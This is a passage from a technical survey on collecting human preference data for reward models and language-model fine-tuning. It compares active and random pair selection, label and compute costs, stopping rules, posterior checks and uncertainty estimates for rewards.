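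Among the rules that needed only two judgements per prompt, choosing pairs with a large expected gap in quality worked best for fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs beat one trained on 60,000 random pairs. Choosing the most uncertain pairs was worse for fine-tuning than choosing at random. It gave a slightly better reward model, but the difference of 0.019 is just below the researchers' own threshold.

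The last row suggests that much of the fine-tuning gain didn't depend on learning from earlier answers. Its rule always paired a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and assumed that the larger model's response was better. The rule needed no judge or posterior, and it had the highest fine-tuning score. But it produced a poor reward model, and its advantage disappeared with two other fine-tuning methods.

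The reduction in data was also smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs, about a third fewer, to match training on the full dataset without active selection. People who want a reward function to evaluate policies are therefore unlikely to get the sixfold or greater reduction seen in fine-tuning.

These savings are in judgements, not computation. Before running their experiments, the researchers generated and scored 30 responses to each of 60,000 prompts, or 1.8 million responses in total.

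### Why the results differ

The three 2026 studies differ in almost every part of the process.

| Study | Responses available | Selection rule | Source of labels | What the pairs train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | 16 from the current model | Ensemble disagreement | Gemini-based simulator | Mainly a reward model |
| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | Several from the current model | Uncertain prompts, then a large implicit reward gap | Reward models and GPT-5 | The language model |
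| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | One from each of 30 models | Several, of which a large predicted gap worked best | Language-model judge | Either one, in separate tests |

Selecting pairs by uncertainty probably gave conflicting results because the pairs were used for different purposes. A reward model learns most from an answer it couldn't predict. DPO uses the same answer to change the language model directly, and a clear difference in quality is a better guide to what should change. The DeepMind algorithm sends the rater the pair with the greatest disagreement, but also trains the language model on pairs with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. This fits the results of *ActiveUltraFeedback*, where uncertain pairs were bad for fine-tuning and pairs with large gaps were good.

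The quality of the selection signal matters too. Both successful studies estimated rewards with an ensemble. *Random Is Hard to Beat* used the language model's implicit reward, which may be unreliable. Tang and colleagues found that even their online models did no better than guessing when they used this kind of measure to rank their own responses. Their models were trained with a different loss, so the finding may not apply to DPO. If it does, the active method was choosing its pairs almost at random.

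Selection can help more when the pool is varied. Answers from 30 models of very different sizes are likely to include both excellent and terrible ones, while several answers from one model may be similar. This can't be the whole explanation, because Asghari and colleagues also sampled from a single model and still gained from selection.

None of the three studies asked people any questions during its experiments. The tenfold saving could be smaller with human raters, who may make the most mistakes on the pairs on which an ensemble's members disagree.

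The evidence for collecting fresh data is stronger than the evidence for selecting questions, since fresh data helped on Atari games, on simulated robots and with several sizes of language model. Part of that benefit can be had without new answers, by using a reward model to score new responses. Selecting questions can help a great deal, but only with a suitable selection rule and a reliable estimate of uncertainty. Random pairs of fresh responses are the right baseline for a selection method, because a method that beats an old dataset may do so only because its responses are fresh.

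### The case for one-shot data

A one-shot dataset doesn't require annotators to wait for a computer. Suppose a comparison takes five minutes and 64 people are available. Collecting 20,000 answers interactively in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, or 26 hours of answering, plus the time for 313 updates. The same people would need 260 hours to give 200,000 answers for a one-shot dataset. But 1,000 people could finish the one-shot dataset in 17 hours, while an interactive method with batches of 64 can't use more than 64 people at a time.

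A fixed dataset is also easier to check. Auditors can look for careless annotators and missing topics before training starts, and two teams can compare their algorithms on identical answers. In an interactive project, changing the algorithm changes the questions, so an exact comparison would require people to answer again. The statistics are also simpler with a fixed dataset, which doesn't need a final round of repeated comparisons like the one in Zhao and Jun's guaranteed algorithm.

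A fixed dataset can also be reused to teach different behaviours. Shin and colleagues used recordings of a simulated robot moving between random points in an open maze. None of the recordings showed a complete lap, but a person's comparisons of short segments were enough to train a policy that circled the maze anticlockwise. Other answers about the same recordings taught the robot to trace a "Z" or stay near the top. Six participants in a small user study also taught it to circle the maze.

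Answers collected in one interactive project may be less useful in the next. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, a new model trained on the shuffled online data usually did little better than one trained on the original dataset, even though the shuffled data contained everything the successful model had learned from.

Fixed recordings also avoid the danger of running an unfinished policy, which may matter more than the price of the answers. But they are limited by what they cover, as D1 and D2 are in the brick game.

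A team can combine features of both approaches. It can collect answers once and still train online against the resulting reward model. It can also collect answers in a few large rounds, as periodic RLHF does, so that annotators can do other work between rounds.

### Label prices and compute prices

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that training on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing. The 5,000 labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. At those prices, halving the number of labels would have saved only $18, so a method that did this but doubled the computing would have lost money.

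For a larger project, let $n_0$ be the number of labels needed in a one-shot dataset and $n_1$ the number needed interactively. If interaction adds a cost of $E$, it pays when the price of a label is above

$$c^* = \frac{E}{n_0-n_1}$$

All prices in this example are assumptions. Annotators earn $24 an hour and take five minutes per comparison, so a human label costs $2. A label from an AI judge costs 1 cent. Computing costs $5,000 for the one-shot project and $50,000 for the interactive one, because the interactive project generates many more responses and keeps updating its models. The one-shot project needs 200,000 labels.

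With a tenfold saving in labels and $45,000 of extra computing, interactive questions break even with a fixed dataset at 25 cents per label. This assumes annotators are not paid while the models update. Paying 64 people to wait ten minutes after each of 313 batches would add about $80,000 and raise the break-even price to about 70 cents.

| Assumed case | One-shot cost | Interactive cost |
|---|---|---|
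| Human labels, tenfold saving, no paid waiting | $405,000 | $90,000 |
| Human labels, tenfold saving, paid waiting | $405,000 | $170,000 |
| Human labels, twofold saving, paid waiting | $405,000 | $650,000 |
| AI labels, tenfold saving | $7,000 | $50,200 |

In the third case, the interactive project needs 100,000 labels in 1,563 batches, so waiting alone costs $400,000. Larger batches would reduce the cost of waiting. In the tenfold case, for example, waiting would cost about $8,000 instead of $80,000 if each person answered ten questions between updates, though the project might need more answers because it would update less often.

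The cost of active selection should be calculated separately from the cost of fresh data, because a project can collect fresh data and choose its questions at random. The active method in *Random Is Hard to Beat* took 172 seconds longer per cycle than random selection, a twentyfold increase in computing time. On a graphics processor that rents for an assumed $3 an hour, this adds about 14 cents. Whether that is worth paying depends on the price of labels. Even if each cycle produced only one label, active selection would break even by reducing the number of $2 human labels by 7 percent. With AI labels at 1 cent each, it would have to reduce the number to about a ninth.

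A sensible approach is to start with the least expensive changes. If the system can safely produce fresh behaviour, the first step is to train against a reward model fitted to the existing labels. When that model becomes unreliable on the new behaviour, the next step is to collect another round of random fresh pairs. Selection is worth adding if labels cost more than the break-even price and a trial shows that selected pairs beat random ones on the actual goal, whether that is a better policy or a more accurate reward model. A one-shot dataset is the better choice if labels cost little or if running an unfinished policy is dangerous, provided the dataset covers the behaviour in question.

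## Checking the result and deciding when to stop

Most rules for when to stop asking questions depend on the posterior. The posterior can concentrate on the wrong reward, so someone also has to check it before relying on what was learned.

### When another question isn't worth asking

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed budget, such as 60 questions. It's easy to plan, and an overconfident posterior can't end the session early. But it doesn't adjust to the answers, so a session may continue even if someone's preferences are clear after ten questions, or end while they're still ambiguous.

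Engineers can also stop when new answers no longer change the policy. This is risky because answers to uninformative questions don't change it either. If the program in the brick game keeps asking about D1 and D2, the probability of each of the three candidates stays at one third and the policy stays M. Engineers who stop after three rounds without a change would end the session after three answers, none of which concerned upper bricks.

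Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost from each question's information gain and stop when even the best available question comes out negative. The cost can reflect the time an answer takes or the number of similar questions the person has already seen. They give a proof that this is the right time to stop for a robot that maximises information gain. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* reports that, in simulations of four tasks, the rule came close to the best possible total of information minus cost. Someone still has to decide how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth. In those simulations, the researchers set the cost by looking at when learning levelled off for 100 simulated users.

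An answer can also give information without improving the decision. Once the person has preferred M to D2, asking again gives 0.26 bits, but neither answer would make D2 better than M. A second answer for M would confirm M, and an answer for D2 would only make their mean returns equal, at 2 each. A rule that stops when the next answer can't improve the decision would therefore stop here, which is slightly too early. Two answers in a row for D2 would make D2 the better choice, so asking two more questions raises expected return by about 0.08 points.

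Asking more questions can even reduce accuracy. *APRICOT* (2024) uses language models to learn people's preferences for household robot tasks. Too many questions lowered its accuracy on the more complex preferences, such as rules with exceptions. The researchers had expected accuracy to rise with the number of questions and then level off.

### Stopping on a performance bound

A bound links the decision to how well the policy is likely to perform. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this for robots that learn from demonstrations. They measure a policy's loss as a share of the gap between the best policy and random behaviour:

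$$\text{normalised loss} = \frac{V^*_R - V^\pi_R}{V^*_R - V^{\text{random}}_R}$$

A loss of 0 means the policy is as good as possible, and 1 means it is no better than acting at random. This makes a threshold such as 0.3 meaningful even though the scale of the reward is arbitrary. The robot computes the loss for every reward function sampled from the posterior and stops asking when the 95 percent upper bound on the loss falls below the threshold.

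Trinh and colleagues compared this rule with stopping when the policy hadn't changed for several demonstrations and with stopping when the policy matched every demonstration in a held-out set. In grid and driving tasks, the bound almost always correctly indicated whether the policy was good enough, and it needed at least 25 percent fewer demonstrations than the held-out test. Waiting for an unchanged policy took slightly fewer demonstrations than the bound but was much less accurate. In two tasks with continuous states, the bound needed the fewest demonstrations.

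Eleven people then taught a simulated robot. With the bound, they had to give demonstrations in 22 to 25 percent of the possible states, compared with 45 to 69 percent with the other rules. They also rated the resulting policies higher on average, though the difference was not statistically significant. Some of their demonstrations were poor, but the method seems able to tolerate this. In simulation, the robot wrongly signaled that it was ready less than 5 percent of the time, as long as fewer than about 20 percent of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

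Using the same rule with comparisons would require finding the best policy for every sampled reward function, the slow step that Bayesian REX avoids. Trinh and colleagues' other criterion, whether the policy beats a baseline by a chosen percentage, is a better fit because with a linear reward it requires only the feature totals of the two policies. The plain difference in return is safer than a percentage when the baseline's return could be zero or negative. In the brick game, M's return minus D2's is 3, 0 or −3 points, depending on the candidate. After the person prefers M, the 95 percent bound on this difference is 0, so M is probably at least as good as D2.

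Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, studied bound-based stopping with comparisons. Their program looks for the best of several options by asking how many times better one option is than another, so it learns scores for the options rather than a reward function. It stops when there is at most a 10 percent posterior probability that the leading option is more than 5 percent worse than the best. With n options, each session begins with n questions, and the program then asks at most 2n more. The table counts only these additional questions, and each row shows averages over 1,000 simulated sessions.

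| Options | Noise in the answers | Further questions asked | Maximum of further questions | Sessions ended by the bound | Share of those with a loss above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Low | 14.0 | 22 | 68% | 0.4% |
| 11 | Medium | 16.4 | 22 | 51% | 1.8% |
| 11 | High | 18.2 | 22 | 36% | 7.6% |
| 15 | Low | 20.2 | 30 | 70% | 0.1% |
| 15 | Medium | 23.7 | 30 | 49% | 3.5% |
| 15 | High | 26.6 | 30 | 28% | 9.5% |

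The failure rate stayed below the 10 percent limit in every row. But when the program started from a more optimistic guess about the noise, the rate rose above 17 percent in the high-noise cases. The stopping rule was usually about as accurate as a fixed budget of at least the same average length. Its practical advantage is that it shows which sessions met the standard and which ran out of questions.

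A posterior bound stays valid when earlier answers determine later questions, because the posterior already includes those answers. However, the bound holds only on average over the prior, whereas Zhao and Jun prove a guarantee for any true weights that fit their model.

### A mistaken answer in the brick game

Suppose upper bricks are worth a point, but the person mistakenly chooses D2 over M. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this happens 4.7 percent of the time. The table shows the effect of the mistake and of asking the same question again.

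| | Before | After the slip | Then one vote for M | Then a second vote for M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of (1, 1) | 0.333 | 0.032 | 0.133 | 0.253 |
| Probability of (1, 0) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.735 | 0.735 |
| Probability of (1, −1) | 0.333 | 0.635 | 0.133 | 0.013 |
| M's mean return | 2 | 0.19 | 2 | 2.72 |
| M's bound | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

If the engineers can use only M or D2, the slip makes them choose D2. This loses 3 points if upper bricks are valuable, but the posterior probability of that is now only 3.2 percent. The 95 percent bound on the loss is therefore 0, and a rule that ends the session when this bound is low would end it immediately after the slip.

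The bound is working as intended. If the three candidates are equally likely, a single answer leads to the wrong choice in 3.2 percent of sessions. But nothing identifies this session as one of them. The program assigned equal probability to both answers, so the mistake didn't stand out as unlikely.

A simple precaution is to recompute the result with each answer left out in turn. With stored samples, this means dividing each sample's weight by the probability of the omitted answer under that sample. If leaving out a single answer changes which policy is chosen, the program should ask that question again.

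### How a confident posterior can be wrong

Mistaken answers are one of several problems that can produce a reassuring bound, and each leaves different signs.

| Problem | Effect on the posterior | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | Settles on the best weights for an incomplete list of features | Predictions stop improving while people still answer consistently |
| $\beta$ set too high | Becomes too narrow | Confident predictions fail too often |
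| Random walk that hasn't mixed | Covers only some of the plausible weights | Walks from different starting points give different bounds |
| Mistaken answers | Moves towards the wrong weights | Repeated questions get different answers |
| Several people with different preferences | Settles on a compromise that may suit nobody | People agree with themselves but not with each other |

### Running several random walks

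A random walk has mixed when it has visited all the plausible weights in proportion to their posterior probability. A single walk can appear to have mixed when it hasn't. Zhou and Biyik point out that the posterior for a neural network can have many separate peaks, and a walk may stay near one of them.

One can check the result by running several walks from widely separated starting points. Suppose the plausible values of the upper weight in the brick game form two clusters, around 1 and −1, and a walk rarely crosses between them. One walk stays near 1 and another near −1, each with a variance of 0.04. The first walk puts M's bound at about 4.0, and the second puts it at about −2.0.

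The Gelman-Rubin statistic summarises this kind of disagreement. If $W$ is the average variance within the walks and $B$ is the variance of their means, then for long walks

$$\hat R \approx \sqrt{\frac{W+B}{W}}$$

Here $W = 0.04$ and $B = 2$, so $\hat R$ is about 7. It should be very close to 1, and a common limit is 1.01. Engineers should also compare the bounds, because the walks' means can match before their tails do. The walks can run in parallel, so the check needn't add much waiting time. A walk that starts where the previous one ended can miss the same regions, so the final check needs new starting points.

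Agreement between walks shows only that the posterior was probably computed correctly. If the features or the answers are wrong, every walk will converge to the same wrong posterior.

### Testing predictions on random comparisons

To find errors in the model itself, the program can predict answers it hasn't used and check that its predictions are accurate and well calibrated. A hundred held-out answers take about seven minutes to collect at four seconds each. If the accuracy is 80 percent, they give an estimate that is good to within about 8 points, which is enough to reveal a serious problem but not a subtle one.

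The test pairs have to include the behaviour engineers plan to use. In the brick game, every candidate predicts a 73 percent preference for D2 over D1, so a test on those two recordings can't show whether the posterior is right about M. A useful test set would include rollouts of M and of any policy that might replace it.

The program should draw test pairs at random, because the questions it selected for learning aren't typical. Suppose it predicts 95 percent of answers correctly on easy pairs and 55 percent on hard ones, and nine pairs in ten are easy. Its accuracy over all pairs is 91 percent. If half of the selected questions are hard, its accuracy on them is 75 percent. A selection rule that prefers pairs with an obvious winner would make the accuracy look too high.

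*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) distinguishes this problem from overfitting, which arises when a model is tested on answers it learned from. Reusing the selected questions as a test set causes both problems.

Weighting the answers can correct for this selection. In the example, easy pairs make up 90 percent of the pool but 50 percent of the questions, so each easy answer gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each hard answer gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted accuracy is again 91 percent. *Active Testing* (2021) uses a correction of this kind and finds that, with it, well-chosen test questions can give a more precise estimate than random ones. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) reports 1,000 trials of a later method, in which uncorrected estimates were biased and corrected ones had a bias of about zero.

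The correction works only if every pair had some chance of being selected. An algorithm that always picks the highest-scoring question gives most pairs no chance, and weighting can't correct for that. It's usually simpler to set aside some randomly chosen questions for testing and keep their answers out of the posterior until the test is over.

### Repeating questions and varying the noise

Repeated questions show how much of the prediction error comes from inconsistent answers. If a person picks the same option with probability $p$ each time, two answers agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. When the agreement rate over many questions is $a$, no reward function can predict more than this share of single answers:

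$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

If people give the same answer to a repeated question 82 percent of the time, the ceiling on prediction accuracy is 90 percent. If the learned reward predicts only 70 percent of answers and more answers don't help, inconsistency can't explain the gap. Likely causes are a missing feature or a preference that doesn't fit a weighted sum of features. Repeated questions should be well spaced, since people who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are.

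Repeated questions also help to set $\beta$. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which people chose which of two patients should get a kidney. On some repeated questions, people departed from their own usual choice 10 to 18 percent of the time. If the person in the brick game were that unreliable about M and D2, whose returns differ by 3 points under (1, 1), $\beta$ would be between 0.5 and 0.73. The table shows what the single answer "M" would then imply.

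| $\beta$ | Probability that upper bricks are harmful | M's mean return | M's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.2% | 3.27 | −1 |
| 0.73 | 6.7% | 3.60 | −1 |
| 1 | 3.2% | 3.81 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 3.99 | 2 |

The mean changes little, but the bound changes from −1 to 2 when $\beta$ passes 0.84. A bound that depends so heavily on an assumption isn't a good reason to stop. Engineers can ask more questions until the bound holds for every plausible $\beta$ or report the lowest value.

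Held-out predictions can also reveal a bad noise setting during a session. If the assumed noise is too low, the predictions may improve for a few questions and then steadily get worse, as they did in Zhou and Biyik's tests.

### When active questions stop helping

A wrong assumption can do more harm when questions are chosen actively, because each question depends on what the program concluded from earlier answers. Keswani and colleagues examined this for moral preferences, such as who should get a kidney. They simulated people who answered up to 50 questions about options with 3 to 15 features, and compared random questions with two active methods, one of which maximises information gain.

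In the first test, people changed their minds partway through. With five features, questions chosen by information gain often overtook random questions again soon after the change. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse. The early answers still influenced which questions came next, even though they described preferences the person no longer held.

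The researchers also gave people preferences that the program couldn't represent. Some people followed if-then rules, some let the importance of one feature depend on another, and some used features that the program couldn't see. The advantage of active questions shrank as these preferences got further from the program's linear model, and in the worst cases it disappeared.

The effect of noise depended on its source. When people had stable weights but made errors in comparing the options, as Bradley-Terry assumes, questions chosen by information gain still beat random ones, even with a lot of noise. When the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, which Bradley-Terry does not describe, active questions had almost no advantage.

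These are simulations, so they show what could go wrong but not how often. The kidney study suggests the concern is realistic, because many participants' weights changed considerably over ten daily sessions. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving early answers less weight if preferences are likely to change, but this requires knowing about the problem in advance. Repeated questions can also help detect it. If answers differ more when the repeats are further apart, the person's preferences are probably changing. Asking a few random questions throughout the session would also show whether active selection is still helping.

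### Answers pooled from many people

Suppose half the people in the brick game think each upper brick adds a point and the other half think it subtracts one. Four people compare M with D2; two choose M and two choose D2. The posterior then gives (1, 0) a probability of 94 percent, even though nobody holds that view. The harmful candidate drops to 3.1 percent and M's bound rises to 2, yet M is worth −1 to half the people.

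Held-out answers from the same crowd wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the candidate (1, 0) predicts an even split between M and D2, and the crowd produces one. Repeated questions would reveal it if the program records who gave each answer. Each person would repeat their earlier answer about 91 percent of the time, while (1, 0) predicts 50 percent.

Conflicting preferences may also be why PreferenceEKF and the four methods tested against it all predicted crowdsourced answers poorly. Zhou and Biyik suspect this but didn't test it, and careless answers or missing features could have had the same effect.

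Conflicting preferences require separate weights for each person or group. A posterior with several peaks, which PreferenceEKF's Gaussian can't represent, wouldn't necessarily be enough, because each of its samples is still one reward function for everybody. In the brick game, the posterior settles on (1, 0) even without a Gaussian approximation. Fitting each annotator separately would be a good test, if each has given enough answers. If predictions improve, disagreement between annotators was at least part of the problem.

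### Uncertainty estimates for language-model rewards

*RewardUQ* tests how well uncertainty estimates hold up for language-model rewards. It compares four methods:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model
- an ensemble of eight lightly fine-tuned copies of a language model
- dropout in a model trained with DPO
- a Bayesian linear layer on top of a frozen model

Each method predicts a reward for each response, with an interval around it. A prediction about which of two responses is better counts as confident if their intervals don't overlap. A good method makes many confident predictions that are right and few that are wrong. The researchers trained the models on three public datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each, and tested them on RewardBench, a standard collection of comparisons.

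No method was best everywhere, and the starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs gave more accurate predictions, and more of their correct predictions were confident. Larger models also did better, but with diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

Calibration was reasonable in most cases, with predicted and observed frequencies differing by less than 10 percentage points on average. One clear exception was the ensemble of small networks, whose bounds became much less reliable on a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters.

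These results don't mean that the intervals can serve as 95 percent bounds. The researchers chose the interval widths by hand, using two standard deviations for the small networks and half a standard deviation for the Bayesian linear layer. They also looked for settings that met calibration limits on a validation set, so a team that skips this step may get worse results.

The researchers deliberately did not test training a language model on the rewards. That case is harder because training pushes the model toward responses that the reward model overrates, as happened with the overrated policy in Beam Rider. Before relying on an interval for a newly trained model, a team would still need people to judge random pairs that include that model's responses.
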